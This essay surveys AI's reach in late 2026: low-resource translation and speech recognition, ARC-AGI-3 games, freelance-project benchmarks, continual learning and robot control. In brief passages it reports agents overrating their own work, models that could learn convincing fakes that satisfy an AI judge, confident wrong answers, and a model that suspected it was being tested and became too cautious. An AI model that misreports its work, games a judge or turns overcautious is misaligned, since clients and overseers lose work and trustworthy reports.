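A Spanish speaker who has never studied Portuguese can usually follow a Portuguese news article but couldn't write one. Language models have a similar weakness. Alastruey and colleagues measured it with BOUQuET, a set of sentences that linguists wrote for the purpose and that people have translated into 275 languages. The score, chrF++, compares a translation with a human one by counting the short sequences of letters and words they share, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had these results:

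| Translated sentences that Meta could find in the language | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 million | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| 1 million to 50 million | 49.9 | 43.7 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 33.6 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 25.4 | 16.0 |
| Fewer than 1,000 | 24.3 | 13.4 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the score behaves differently across languages. But the gap between them grows from one point to about ten as data become scarcer. Output that scores in the low teens is nearly useless, since even unrelated text shares some letters with the right answer.

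GPT-OSS is well behind the best models of late 2026, which are probably better at many of the mid-sized languages but still fail at some of the smallest. Thronson, Purushothama and Zeldes (2026), in *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax*, asked chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini to translate sentences from several languages, and judged the translations substantially inaccurate for Beja (from Sudan and its neighbours), Chintang (Nepal), Chukchi (the Russian Far East) and Xibe (north-western China). The researchers were looking for languages the models didn't know, so the results don't show how many such languages there are.

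Models can also do poorly in languages with millions of speakers. *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (Olofsson, 2026) describes SAHARA, a 2025 benchmark covering 517 African languages and 16 kinds of task. Models did much worse in most of these languages, including Hausa and Kinyarwanda, than in English. Safety training also carries over poorly. In a 2026 test with harmful requests, models refused less than half as often in some West African languages as in English.

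For most languages, there is little evidence of how well AI performs. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Many of the available tests are translated from English and may leave out what local users need. For example, a health exam written for Americans may have little on tuberculosis, which is common in India. A model could pass the Hindi version and still give poor advice to someone with a persistent cough.

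### Meta's translation system for 1,600 languages

Meta's Omnilingual MT (machine translation), released in March 2026, is the widest attempt so far to cover small languages. Its predecessor, No Language Left Behind (NLLB-200), covered about 200 languages.

Alastruey and colleagues collected web pages and PDF files in more than 2,000 languages, Bible translations in about 1,600 and word lists in about 1,000. For many of the languages, the Bible was the only text they had with a translation, and some lacked even that.

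They made up part of the shortage with backtranslation. Suppose a developer has a web page in Wolof, a major language of Senegal, but no translation of it. An existing model translates the page into rough English, and the new model learns to turn that English back into the original Wolof. The English may contain mistakes, but the Wolof that the new model learns to write came from a person, which avoids the main weakness of artificial text in small languages. In an experiment with a small model, backtranslation raised the average score for translating from English into the least-resourced languages from 20.0 to 24.3.

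Meta also paid for new translations. Linguists wrote 605 paragraphs in English, about 34,000 words in total, covering 61 grammatical features such as ways of expressing respect or location. Translators put them into 109 languages with little data. Training an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this material raised its average score for translating English into five African languages from 8.5 to 22.3. That is a large gain from so little text, although a score of 22 is still poor.

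Another improvement came when Meta doubled the vocabulary of tokens to 256,000 entries. Across 212 language varieties, an average sentence took 81 tokens with the original Llama 3 vocabulary and 45 with the new one.

Alastruey and colleagues built two kinds of model from these materials. OMT-LLaMA is a normal language model with further training on many languages, and it can write in more than 1,000 of them. It comes in sizes of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. OMT-NLLB has 3 billion parameters and separate parts for reading and writing. The reading part turns a sentence in any of 1,600 languages into numbers that represent its meaning, and the writing part expresses that meaning in one of about 250 languages. OMT-NLLB is generally better than OMT-LLaMA at understanding the smallest languages, but it can't write in most of them.

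### What the Bible test measures

No ordinary set of test sentences exists in 1,600 languages, so Alastruey and colleagues used the Gospel of John. They kept it out of their own training data and had the models translate it between English and 1,560 other languages. They chose John because the Gospels are available in more languages than any other part of the Bible, and because John differs most from the other three.

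To decide how many languages a model understood well enough, the researchers needed a quality threshold. Human raters score translations from 1 to 5, and an average of 2.5 roughly means that the translations convey a sentence's core meaning in most cases. Nobody could rate translations in 1,560 languages by hand, so the researchers used a program to score them and converted its scores into estimated human ratings.

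| What the system can do | Number of languages |
|---|---|
| Translate into English at a "good" standard (3.5 or higher) | About 130 |
| Translate into English at a "passable" standard (2.5 or higher) | 440 with OMT-LLaMA, 416 with OMT-NLLB |
| Translate from English with "non-trivial" quality | About 1,200 |
| Translate into English with "non-trivial" quality | About 1,600 |

NLLB-200 reached the passable standard in 221 languages and the good standard in about 130. Meta's new system roughly doubled the first number, making many more languages partly intelligible, but did not increase the second.

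For translation from English, "non-trivial" means only that the output scored better than near-random text, so a translation can qualify and still be useless to a reader. Other models scored above that level in 300 to 400 languages, and OMT-LLaMA did so in about 1,200.

Testing models on the Bible probably overstates how well they understand a language. Most were probably trained on all of it, at least in English, so a model that recognises a few names in a verse may be able to reproduce the rest. About 30% of the verses in John also closely resemble verses elsewhere in the Bible, which Meta did use for training. The test covers only one subject, in language that is often old and formal. None of the automatic scores properly measures whether a translation into a small language is grammatical or natural.

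Human raters have checked a much smaller sample, covering 57 combinations of source and target language. OMT-LLaMA beat the strongest rival in 44 of them, and its average rating was 3.38, compared with 2.67. The gain was largest for translation from well-resourced languages into poorly resourced ones, where the rating rose from 1.61 to 2.99. Alastruey and colleagues say the overall improvement took many combinations from "useless" to "useful", but only halfway to "really good". A few combinations still failed almost completely, including Spanish to Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico.

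### Small specialists and large general models

Meta's small translation models matched or beat a much larger general-purpose model. On the BOUQuET benchmark, averaged over both translation directions, the specialized models scored 33.5 with 1 billion parameters and 36.7 with 8 billion, while Llama 3 scored 32.9 with 70 billion. This supports the case for specialized models, but the comparison covered only open rivals, not the leading commercial models.

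The advantage also disappeared in languages with fewer than 1,000 translated sentences, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama beat all four of Meta's specialised models in both directions. Specialised training apparently helps only when there is enough data. When there isn't, a larger model may generalise better from related languages.

Adding languages late is also hard. For 20 of the most difficult languages, Alastruey and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama model extra training and put relevant example translations in its prompts, and it scored 20.1 when translating from English. OMT-LLaMA, which had trained on far more languages from an earlier stage, scored 24.1 without the extra training or examples. Developers of a universal system would therefore probably have to include small languages in the main training run instead of adding them to a finished chatbot. Since the curse of multilinguality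 is mild, this need not reduce quality much in the larger languages.

### Learning from speech

Recordings can help with languages that people speak much more than they write. Meta's Omnilingual ASR (automatic speech recognition), released in November 2025, transcribes more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier system had covered.

Keren and colleagues first trained a network on 4.3 million hours of audio without transcripts. The training program hides short stretches of a recording, and the network has to pick the missing piece from a set that also includes wrong ones. This resembles predicting the next word in a text, and it teaches the network about the sounds of many languages without any written text. They then trained it to turn speech into text, using more than 120,000 hours of transcribed recordings.

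They measured the character error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra characters as a percentage of the characters in the correct transcript.

| Transcribed speech in training | Languages | Languages with an error rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 (36%) |

Ten hours of speech is very little compared with the billions of tokens that a text model needs, so the result is encouraging. However, if errors were spread evenly, a character error rate of 10% would put a mistake in 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵). In languages with less than ten hours of speech, the average error rate was 18%, which would put a mistake in almost two-thirds of such words. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true shares are probably lower.

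The kind of recording also affects accuracy. One version of the system had an error rate of 2.9% on clean recordings with only a few speakers per language, but 20.3% on recordings of people answering questions in their own words, which is the kind of speech a voice assistant has to understand. The two collections contain different languages, which may explain part of the gap.

The system can also transcribe a language for which it had no transcripts in training. It was trained on sets of several recordings with transcripts from one language, each followed by a new recording in that language to transcribe. It learned to work out from the examples how the language's sounds are spelled. Keren and colleagues tested this on 32 languages that they had left out of training. The average error rate was 14.4% with ten examples, compared with 26.3% for the best model without examples.

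German was one of the missing languages. Without examples, a model wrote "vas komt als nekstes", a reasonable phonetic spelling of "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"). With examples, its spelling was much more accurate. This is a practical way to add a language, because a community can supply ten recordings without AI expertise. But half of the 32 languages were well-resourced, like German, and the network's untranscribed audio probably included many of them. An unfamiliar language might be harder.

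### Languages without writing, and signed languages

Omnilingual ASR includes only languages with an established writing system, because it needs transcripts in a spelling that speakers recognise. For an unwritten language, bilingual speakers could record sentences and translate them into a second language, and a model could learn to translate the recordings without transcripts. Keren and colleagues adapted Omnilingual ASR, with few changes, to translate speech into text in another language, so the method exists. To answer in an unwritten language, a system would also have to generate speech, which requires good recordings and people who can tell whether the result sounds right.

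Signed languages need a separate effort because a system has to learn them from video. They have their own grammars, which use the hands, the face and the space around the signer, and neither text nor audio records these. A chatbot fluent in written English has therefore learned almost nothing about how to sign. A system could leave out all 150 signed languages and still cover 98% of the world's languages, but it would be odd to call it universal if deaf people couldn't use it in their own language.

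### Learning a language from a grammar book

More than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, though few of them have much other text. If a model could learn a language as a linguist might, by reading its dictionary and grammar in the prompt, it wouldn't need a large training set for that language.

In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested this with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesia and almost no presence online. They gave language models a 500-page grammar book and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. The models did far better with the book than without it, which suggested that they were learning from its explanations.

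Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, then separated the book's explanations from its example translations and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. These are the chrF++ scores:

| What the prompt contained | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| No part of the book | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Only the explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
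| Only the translated examples and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Translated examples with a word-by-word analysis | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for almost all of the improvement. Adding the explanations made no significant difference. Aycock and colleagues concluded that people who want translation for small languages should collect translated sentences before writing more grammar descriptions. Their test had only 100 sentences, and no Kalamang speakers judged the translations, but they got similar results for Nepali and Guarani.

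Models probably have trouble applying a long list of rules. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tests this with invented languages and puts every rule a model needs in the prompt. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars and the sentences got longer. The models often chose the wrong word, made up words or left source words untranslated.

Training can improve this skill. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave small models prompts with dictionary entries, example sentences and passages from grammar books, and rewarded them for accurate translations. They then tested the models on five languages not used in this training, including Kalamang. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the average score rose from 18 to 27 out of 100. When they instead trained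 the model to copy correct translations, it did better on the languages it had practised, but its score on the new ones fell to 9. The model apparently learned how to use a dictionary and examples when it was trained with rewards, but learned particular languages when it was trained to copy.

Explaining the grammar of each sentence to the model can also help. Thronson and colleagues give the English example "the just judges pen firm drafts", which someone with only a dictionary might rearrange as "The firm judges just pen drafts". They therefore added notes to the dictionary entries in the prompt giving each word's role, such as which noun is the subject. This improved translation from all five languages they tried, in experiments that included GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model. Notes by human experts helped most, but notes from simple software also helped, even though it had learned from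 only a few thousand words in some of the languages.

A general account of the grammar helps little because the model has to find the right rule and apply it, whereas a note on the sentence being translated already shows how the rule applies. Models will probably get better at applying rules themselves, as they have in mathematics, but the results are modest for now. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of this research, describes scores between 25 and 55 for translation into English as "almost usable".

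### The goal of reaching 3.4 billion people

On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations announced a joint five-year goal to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in AI to use it "in their own language and voice". The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, UNICEF and the World Bank, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). The commitment, in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, states that "the barrier is no longer the technology". It calls for open data, better tests and investment in local organisations, and adds that people also need electricity, internet access and cheap devices.

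The claim is plausible for the languages that most of these people speak. Speakers are so concentrated that a few hundred languages would probably cover most of the 3.4 billion. Many of these languages have millions of speakers, so organisations can pay people to record and translate enough material to train a model.

The claim is much weaker for the thousands of smaller languages that the strong version of universal AI requires. Money is only part of the problem. Ten hours of transcribed speech in each of the 5,400 or so languages that Omnilingual ASR lacks would total about 54,000 hours, less than half of what Meta had already gathered. But Meta couldn't always find the ten speakers it wanted for each language, and some transcripts began as handwritten notes that someone else had to type up. Where only older people speak a language fluently, the recordings can only be made in the next few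 decades. Even with such data, current methods often produce unreliable translations, so better methods would still help a great deal.

Critics had objected to this way of measuring progress before the commitment appeared. Olofsson argued in April that inclusion depends on who controls the data and who decides whether a system works, but that companies and governments treat it as a matter of adding data. A model that can translate a sentence into Yoruba may still be unable to give reliable health advice in Yoruba. Olofsson also points out that the EU's AI Act doesn't require high-risk systems to work equally well in all the languages of the people they serve. Bhatia and colleagues want local experts to help design the tests, and outsiders to run them independently of the companies. They also suggest that developers consider smaller models for groups of related languages instead of one model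 for every language.

The commitment's signatories accept part of this criticism. They promise to collect data with consent and to support local ownership, and they include Masakhane, a network of African researchers that Olofsson cites as a good example. But community control could conflict with universal coverage. If speakers of a language have the right to decide how others use their recordings, some may refuse to let AI companies train on them, and a system whose developers respected that decision would not learn the language.

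The commitment also sets no minimum standard for what counts as being able to use AI. A coalition that counted every language with "non-trivial" translation could announce success long before a nurse could trust the translations. The Gates Foundation says the members will work out their governance over the coming year, which presumably includes deciding who judges whether the goal has been met.

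## Do the skills carry over to new tasks and to physical work?

A system that understood every language would still fall short of the strong version if it could only do work that resembled its training. Models can do many more kinds of task than they could in 2023. This may be because they have become better at handling unfamiliar tasks, or because developers have trained them on more tasks. Models that generalise should also cope with work that nobody thought to train them for. Otherwise, people will have to keep finding and filling gaps in their training, and rare tasks may never be worth the expense.

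A model that has practised thousands of similar questions may do as well on an ordinary exam as one that works out the answers from scratch, so the score can't distinguish them. Tasks unlike any that are public provide better evidence, especially if testers also measure how much experience a model needs before it succeeds. If a model improves enormously on a famous test but only slightly on an obscure test of the same skill, its developer probably trained it with the famous one in mind.

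### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designs tests that are easy for people but hard for AI. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its latest test, a collection of simple video games with the same name. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter, and they contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

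The foundation made 135 games and published only 25. It keeps the other 110 private, and made them harder and deliberately different from the public ones. A player's score on each level depends on the number of actions it takes:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took, and h is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Credit for beating people is capped. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A model that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%.

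The foundation claims that humans can solve every game, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished. A typical person would therefore fail some of the games, and the human baseline leaves out people who got stuck.

Even so, the gap in March 2026 was huge. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model could get that score by completing the first level of about one game in 13 as efficiently as a person, and completing nothing else.

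ARC Prize then studied 160 runs by two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Both still scored below 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes some of the failures. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth action that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to aim the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, an arcade game with a paddle and a ball, and wasted its moves on that theory. These mistakes suggest that the models rely on resemblance to their training.

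Scores then rose very quickly.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for Fable 5.2 come from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and those for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Faisal gives Fable 5.2 a slightly higher standard score of 81.2%.

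GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapted setup, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when they won. Astra instead wrote compact notes in a kind of improvised algebra, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate experiment that let it run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a guarded maze, then others to handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. Taking notes and writing programs in this way is much closer to working out an unfamiliar game than to relying on memory.

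### What the adapted setup changes

In the standard setup, a model loses its hidden step-by-step reasoning after each move and keeps only any visible notes it wrote.

The adapted setup uses features that the model's developer built for its customers. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record becomes too long, it condenses the older parts, which developers call compaction, instead of cutting them off. On the games that Astra solved with both setups, the adapted one was about 3.7 times as fast and used half as many tokens.

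Astra scored at least 96.7% in the adapted setup at every level of reasoning effort, including none. In the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The standard scores therefore probably reflect its note-taking more than its ability to understand the games.

Chollet considers the adapted setup fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The foundation's early experiments show why he excludes such software. Researchers built software around Claude Opus 4.6 to help it with a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, the software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it, because the understanding that the researchers had built into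 the software didn't transfer.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't treat it as proof of AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games are small, respond the same way every time, and each has a definite goal to discover. Much human work has none of these properties. Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

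Astra also cost far more than human players. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried.

### Whether developers trained for the test

Only the foundation and its testing partners should have seen the private games, but a developer could generate millions of similar ones and train a model on them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, which used puzzles made of coloured grids. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to ARC's number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

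A good score on such puzzles doesn't require general ability. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest general models of its time, scored about 3% on the same benchmark.

Some evidence suggests that specialised practice also contributed to the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and the model scored nearly four times as high as the previous leader. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern is consistent with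 training on that genre of game, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, though his test can't show whether Anthropic did this.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Practice on similar games may account for some of the rise, but it can't easily account for a model that learns the rules of a private game in half as many moves as a person. It is still unclear how far this skill extends beyond games. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

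### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), is a better guide to ordinary work because its tasks come from real clients. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web design. An agent receives the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

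The best agent managed 2.5% at first, or about six projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Part of the increase comes from better software around the models. For the July tests, evaluators gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. Because agents usually rate their own work too highly, a second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision.

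Professionals can often spot failures that other people would easily miss. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows examples from the July models. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone. Fable 5's version looked good at first, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface detail.

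An AI judge didn't catch such problems reliably. The Center adjusted one until it agreed on average with human evaluators about older models, then had it grade GPT-5.5's projects. The judge accepted 17.9% of them, while people accepted 6.3%. Judging the bathroom requires opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting it, which models are weak at. A person therefore still has to check the work, and training a model to satisfy such a judge might only teach it to produce more convincing fakes.

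On the Remote Labor Index, the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, even though METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The models could not do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music or testing a video game in real time, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

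In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six newer models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch is one small research group, and its tasks may be harder than most office work. But Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are among the strongest models available, and they failed at work that Epoch's staff do routinely.

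### Famous theorems and ordinary chores

In mathematics, the same systems have surpassed the best humans on some problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, settling the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. A team of a thousand Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check. Fable 5.2's results outside mathematics look very different.

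| Test of Claude Fable 5.2 | Kind of work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Unfamiliar games | 79% |
| OSWorld 2.1, finished tasks only | Operating a computer | 55% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 41.3% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work | 7.2% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because test writers decide how hard each test is and how to score it. On OSWorld 2.1, for example, Fable 5.2 gets 89% with partial credit and 55% without. Still, anyone who could formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could easily fill in forms on a website, so the models' abilities don't improve together as a person's do.

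One explanation, from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, is that current methods can automate a field if the model knows enough about it and software can tell exactly whether an answer is right. Mathematics meets both conditions, but interior design doesn't meet the second. People also need some knowledge of tax law to reason well about it, so the paper overstates the contrast when it says that human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge of a field in this way. But people pick up the knowledge they need as they go, often from a few examples and with nobody marking their answers.

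Models also differ in how well they recognise the limits of their knowledge. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 gave a wrong answer to 50% of these questions, a higher rate than an earlier Opus model's. Artificial Analysis later put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

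Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. If the first answers 59% of the other 40 wrongly, it gives about 24 wrong answers and says it doesn't know 16 times. At a rate of 4%, the second gives one or two wrong answers. The first is much harder to use without supervision. Gemini's low rate is encouraging because it suggests that frequent guessing comes from how developers train their models and can be avoided. These are factual questions with short answers, though, and a model may be worse at detecting its limits on a task such as designing a bathroom.

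### Learning on the job

A new employee is much more useful after a year of learning how the office works. A language model doesn't improve this way, because its parameters stay fixed and it loses what it learned from a prompt when the conversation ends.

Developers could keep adjusting the parameters as people use the model, which researchers call continual learning. But training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model shared by millions of people might also learn from one company's documents and reveal them to a competitor, or a user could deliberately teach it something harmful. A separate copy for each customer would avoid the leaks, but somebody would have to store every copy and check that it was still safe.

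Companies therefore use substitutes. The most direct is a long context, where the software keeps as much of the history as possible in the prompt and condenses the rest. This works extremely well in ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's scores are near-perfect, but most of the games take people only a few minutes. A year of emails, meetings and half-finished projects would be far too much to keep in a prompt, and condensing it means guessing which details will matter later.

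A second substitute is to let the model write notes and reread them when needed. The standard ARC-AGI-3 setup tests this. Fable 5.2 scored 79% on it, which is much higher than the summer's scores but well below what the same model achieves when it keeps its reasoning. Alexis Fox and co-authors won ARC Prize's 2026 paper award with a variation in which the model uses code to search a complete record of what it saw and did, so it doesn't have to decide in advance what to write down.

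Over longer periods the results are worse. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business for a year. Fable 5.2 did poorly. Mowshowitz reports that Andon Labs found it struggled with memory and paid 40% more for its stock. The model also suspected that its suppliers and customers were part of a test and became too cautious.

The third substitute is further training on the task at hand. In test-time training, a program briefly adjusts a model's parameters using the examples in a new puzzle before the model tries to solve it. This method reached 53.5% on the first ARC-AGI test in 2024. In 2025 a team from Nvidia combined it with artificial puzzles and won that year's contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a model of only 4 billion parameters. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, and Faisal attributes the year's gains partly to this kind of adaptation.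 So a model can learn quickly by changing its parameters. But the puzzles come with clear examples, which an employee's experience usually lacks. The contests also don't show whether a model could learn a thousand such lessons in a row without forgetting the earlier ones.

These substitutes work well for tasks that last hours or days, but none yet gives a model what an employee gains in a year. They are least suited to skills that people can't easily put into words, and physical work depends on many such skills.

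### How robots learn to move

Most general-purpose robot models work on the same principle as language models. A developer starts with a network that has already learned from pictures and text. People then use remote control to make a robot fold towels or stack boxes, while computers record its camera images, its instruction and the movement of every joint. The network learns from these recordings to predict the next short stretch of movement, given the images and the instruction. Researchers call the result a vision-language-action model. They can improve it with reinforcement learning on real robots or in simulation.

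Data for training robots are scarce because people have not spent 30 years uploading robot movements to the web. Online videos show people folding towels, but not how hard they grip or which commands would make a robot's hand do the same. Recordings from one robot may also be of limited use for another with different joints. If a company paid 100 people to each operate robots for 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, they would record 200,000 hours a year. At that rate, they would need more than 21 years to match the 4.3 million hours of audio used to train Meta's speech recognition system.

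In late 2026, general language models got around part of this shortage. They can interpret camera images and write code that moves a robot, using what they have learned about objects, geometry and programming. Playground, a company that ranks robot models, now places language models first and second, ahead of every system designed for robots. Across the five benchmarks in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August, and to 43% in the next three months.

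RoboDojo, a benchmark that uses a simulated two-armed robot, shows a similar jump. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says the model has improved even at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on, and shows it controlling real robots that unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube. If that is right, it is some of the best evidence that skills carry over, because robot control is very different from the text and code that make up most of a language model's training. However, Anthropic's wording doesn't rule out training on related tasks.

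### Unfamiliar rooms, laundry and dishes

Household work requires a robot to cope with rooms and objects it hasn't seen. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this in simulation with ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. A separate program kept the robot balanced.

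In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, scoring 71 out of 100 and fully completing 61 of its 100 attempts. Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5. GPT-6 Astra, which is only two months older than GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 46.1.

Some tasks were easy. All nine models steered the robot around packages in a warehouse without touching them, and GPT-6.2 Astra got full marks for playing a toy piano. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together placed five dishes in the rack. The main difficulty was grasping. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. In an extra experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once.

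Five practice runs and a file of notes weren't enough for the models to learn the missing skill. A model can write down that the plate slipped, but it still has to find the right grip, which people do largely by touch. This makes Erdil's prediction that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027 look ambitious, although systems trained specifically on laundry may do much better than these language models.

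Real robots do best where little changes. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a set of tasks with a robot dog that teams of Anthropic staff had attempted in August 2025. Claude was about 20 times as fast as the fastest team. The staff weren't robotics experts, but an older Claude couldn't work out how to connect to the dog, so the result shows how quickly AI has learned to program robots. Ilie and colleagues say robotics is still far from solved.

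Slowness and cost are further obstacles, but better software can reduce both. In a Robocurve experiment, GPT-6 Astra controlled two robotic arms that had to stand three bottles upright, which a person could do in a few seconds. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, taking a median of 16.6 minutes and using $164 of computing per attempt. With new control software, the same model succeeded all ten times, in four minutes and for about $13 per attempt.

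### Physical work and the strong version

Playground calculates that if the pace since September continues, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. Three months is a short basis for a forecast, and the first gains may have come from easy improvements, such as letting the models send several commands at once. But the strong version has until 2050 or later, so progress could slow considerably and still be fast enough.

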